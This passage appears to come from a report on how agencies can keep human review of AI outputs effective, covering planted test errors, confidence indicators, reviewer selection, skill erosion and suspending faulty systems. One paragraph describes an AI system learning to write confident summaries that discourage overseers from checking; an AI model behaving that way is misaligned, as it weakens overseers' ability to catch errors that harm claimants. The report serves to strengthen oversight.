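An agency might plant eight claims a month in each officer's queue, four with wrong outputs and four with right ones, so that it can also measure how often officers override right outputs. At 10 minutes each, the planted claims would take each officer 80 minutes a month. They would also raise the share of flags in the queue that are wrong from 2% to nearly 4%.

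Managers should be slow to judge individual officers by how many planted errors they catch. An officer who catches six of the 12 planted errors she reviews in three months has a catch rate of 50%, with a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way. For a team of 20 officers, the margin is about 9 points, assuming the same correlation of 0.1 between one officer's results as in the earlier test. That is precise enough to detect a large fall in the team's catch rate.

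In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call such planted errors canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a move to other work or retraining. A single miss is probably too weak a signal for retraining. An officer who catches 60% of errors has an 87% chance of missing at least one of the four in any month, so she would be sent for retraining most months. A break is much less disruptive and might be a reasonable response to one miss.

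Officers should know that the agency plants claims, roughly how many, why, and who sees the results, but not which claims are planted. UC San Diego Health similarly let its employees know about the simulated emails but not the dates, and assured them that the results would not affect their employment.

That promise matters because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and managers can later use the data to judge performance. Officers who fear for their jobs may start looking for signs that a claim is fake, such as a claimant with no history of phone calls, and neglect the payslips. An agency that needs to know whether an officer is fit to review claims can give her a separate test, announced in advance and long enough to be fair.

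### Showing reviewers which outputs to doubt

A different approach is to help reviewers decide where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 72 doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). The same Lahore team had previously found that planted errors lowered the scores of physicians trained in AI.

In the new trial, the doctors assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

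According to the Lahore University of Management Sciences registration, the light's colour depended on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for ChatGPT's recommendation. The light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green only at 100%.

Doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to the trial's abstract. All the doctors had already trained in using language models, for at least 10 hours under the registered entry rules, so this gain came on top of training, but the trial did not compare ratings with training.

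The doctors saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The light seems more likely, because it showed doctors which cases to examine more closely.

It is also uncertain how well the lights would work on errors that nobody planted. Other models may easily spot a mistake that a researcher inserted but share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself. A doctor would then see a green light beside bad advice. Before a benefits agency uses such a light, it should test the light on flags the agency later reversed and count how many would have been green.

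### Choosing reviewers by ability

Some people may be much better at a reviewing task than others could become through training. The best evidence comes from face comparison, because police and passport staff often check whether two photographs show the same person.

In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) tested people before and after four courses taken by face comparison staff, and compared them with people who had taken unrelated training or training already shown not to work. Two one-hour online courses did not improve students' accuracy. A half-day course also did not improve the accuracy of 204 staff at an Australian government agency, who had worked in face comparison for an average of seven years. Yet 93% of them believed the course had made them better, compared with 31% of the comparison group.

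A three-day course for British police staff did somewhat better. Its 32 trainees improved on two tests with good photographs. But on a test designed to resemble their casework, they were right 72% of the time after the course, compared with 71% for students without effective training.

Towler and colleagues also describe a study in which passport officers looked for a person among faces that software had selected, as they did in their daily work. The officers got more than half of the decisions wrong, the same rate as untrained people. Because of such results, Towler and colleagues advise agencies to consider recruiting people with a natural aptitude, combining several people's judgements, or combining people with algorithms.

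*Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) reported better detection when airports used an aptitude test in hiring. Half of the test's 256 X-ray images contain a gun or a knife, sometimes rotated or partly hidden behind other objects.

*The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) complicates the case for selecting reviewers in this way. The study compared how people and six facial-recognition systems judge the similarity of faces. Of the nearly 4,000 people who took a standard face-recognition test, those who scored highest agreed most with the systems, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). In the same article, Dobolyi argues that organisations need to measure how good a person is at the task, just as they would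 measure an AI model.

Dobolyi and colleagues measured agreement with the software, so their results don't settle whether the best recognisers would catch more of its false matches. If the software matches two strangers who look alike, a reviewer whose judgements of similarity agree with the software's may think they look alike too. She could be more accurate overall than an average reviewer and still miss the errors that matter most.

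A benefits agency should therefore select reviewers by the share of wrong outputs they catch as well as by their overall accuracy. It could test candidates on 50 files with known answers and have those who do best review flags. But nobody has shown that skill at reviewing claims is as stable as skill at recognising faces. If most officers can learn to review claims well, the agency will gain less from selection and more from training.

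Combining several officers' judgements may be simpler. If three officers are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority decision will be right about 90% of the time. The gain would probably be smaller, because a misleading flag could sway all three. It would also take three times as many hours, so the agency might reserve this method for decisions that could lead to someone losing their home.

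### Whether overseeing AI erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They discuss AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person for approval along the way. An agent handling benefits might collect the wage records, write to the employer, calculate the debt and draft the demand. The officer would approve each step but no longer do any of them herself.

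One account holds that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people lose skills they stop using and repeated approval requests wear down their attention. When an AI agent then makes a serious mistake, the overseer is less able to recognise it than when she did the work herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues add that tired overseers could make the AI itself worse. Developers often train systems on what users approve. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking, and overseers will then check even less.

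Their evidence is suggestive. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed automatic tests. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and accounts from programmers who found supervising agents stultifying.

But Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and much of this evidence concerns people who used AI to write or program. Reduced brain connectivity while writing an essay doesn't show that someone has become worse at finding errors. A direct test would follow two groups of officers for a year, one approving an agent's work and the other deciding claims by hand, and then give both the same files without AI.

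Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the effects may be modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a document from a search engine takes much less effort than following an agent through a long plan while it acts. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show how much skill overseers lose.

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest are worth using even if the effect turns out to be small. An officer could decide a few claims each week without the system, which would keep her in practice and show whether her unaided accuracy is falling. The agency could also move officers between reviewing and other work, and stop rewarding them for the number of claims they close. The researchers did not test these measures, and they note early evidence that people tend to dislike systems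 designed to reduce over-reliance.

### When to retrain, redesign or suspend

A falling catch rate may not mean that officers need another course. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Either sign could mean attention is slipping, but an officer may also be faster because she has become more skilled. The agency should check these signs against the planted claims before it acts.

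| What the agency sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Officers miss one kind of planted error but take as long as before | A skill has faded | Retrain them on that kind of error |
| The catch rate and the minutes per claim fall together | Officers have too many claims | Reduce the caseload |
| Officers miss the same error again soon after retraining | The error is too hard to see | Redesign the screen, for example so that it compares payslip numbers |
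| Officers' first views suddenly differ from the system's output more often | The system or the claims have changed | Check a sample of flags that day, and suspend the system if too many are wrong |

Retraining can't compensate for a system that has become much worse. Suppose an agency's officers review 4,000 flags a month, of which 2% are wrong. If they catch 60% of the 80 wrong flags, 32 claimants a month face a false demand. Then a faulty update raises the share of wrong flags to 20%, so 800 flags a month are wrong. At the same catch rate, 320 claimants face a false demand. Even if a course raised the catch rate to 80%, 160 claimants would still face one, five times as many as before the update.

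The agency should set a limit on such cases in advance and name the person who can switch the system off. Otherwise, managers may spend weeks arguing about whether the figures are bad enough while the demands keep going out. The limit should depend on the harm to claimants, not on how much the agency paid for the software.

An agency can safely switch the system off only if its officers can still choose which claims to examine and decide them without it. The agency could test this by turning off the flags for one day every few months. If the work stops, it should restore those skills before the next faulty update.
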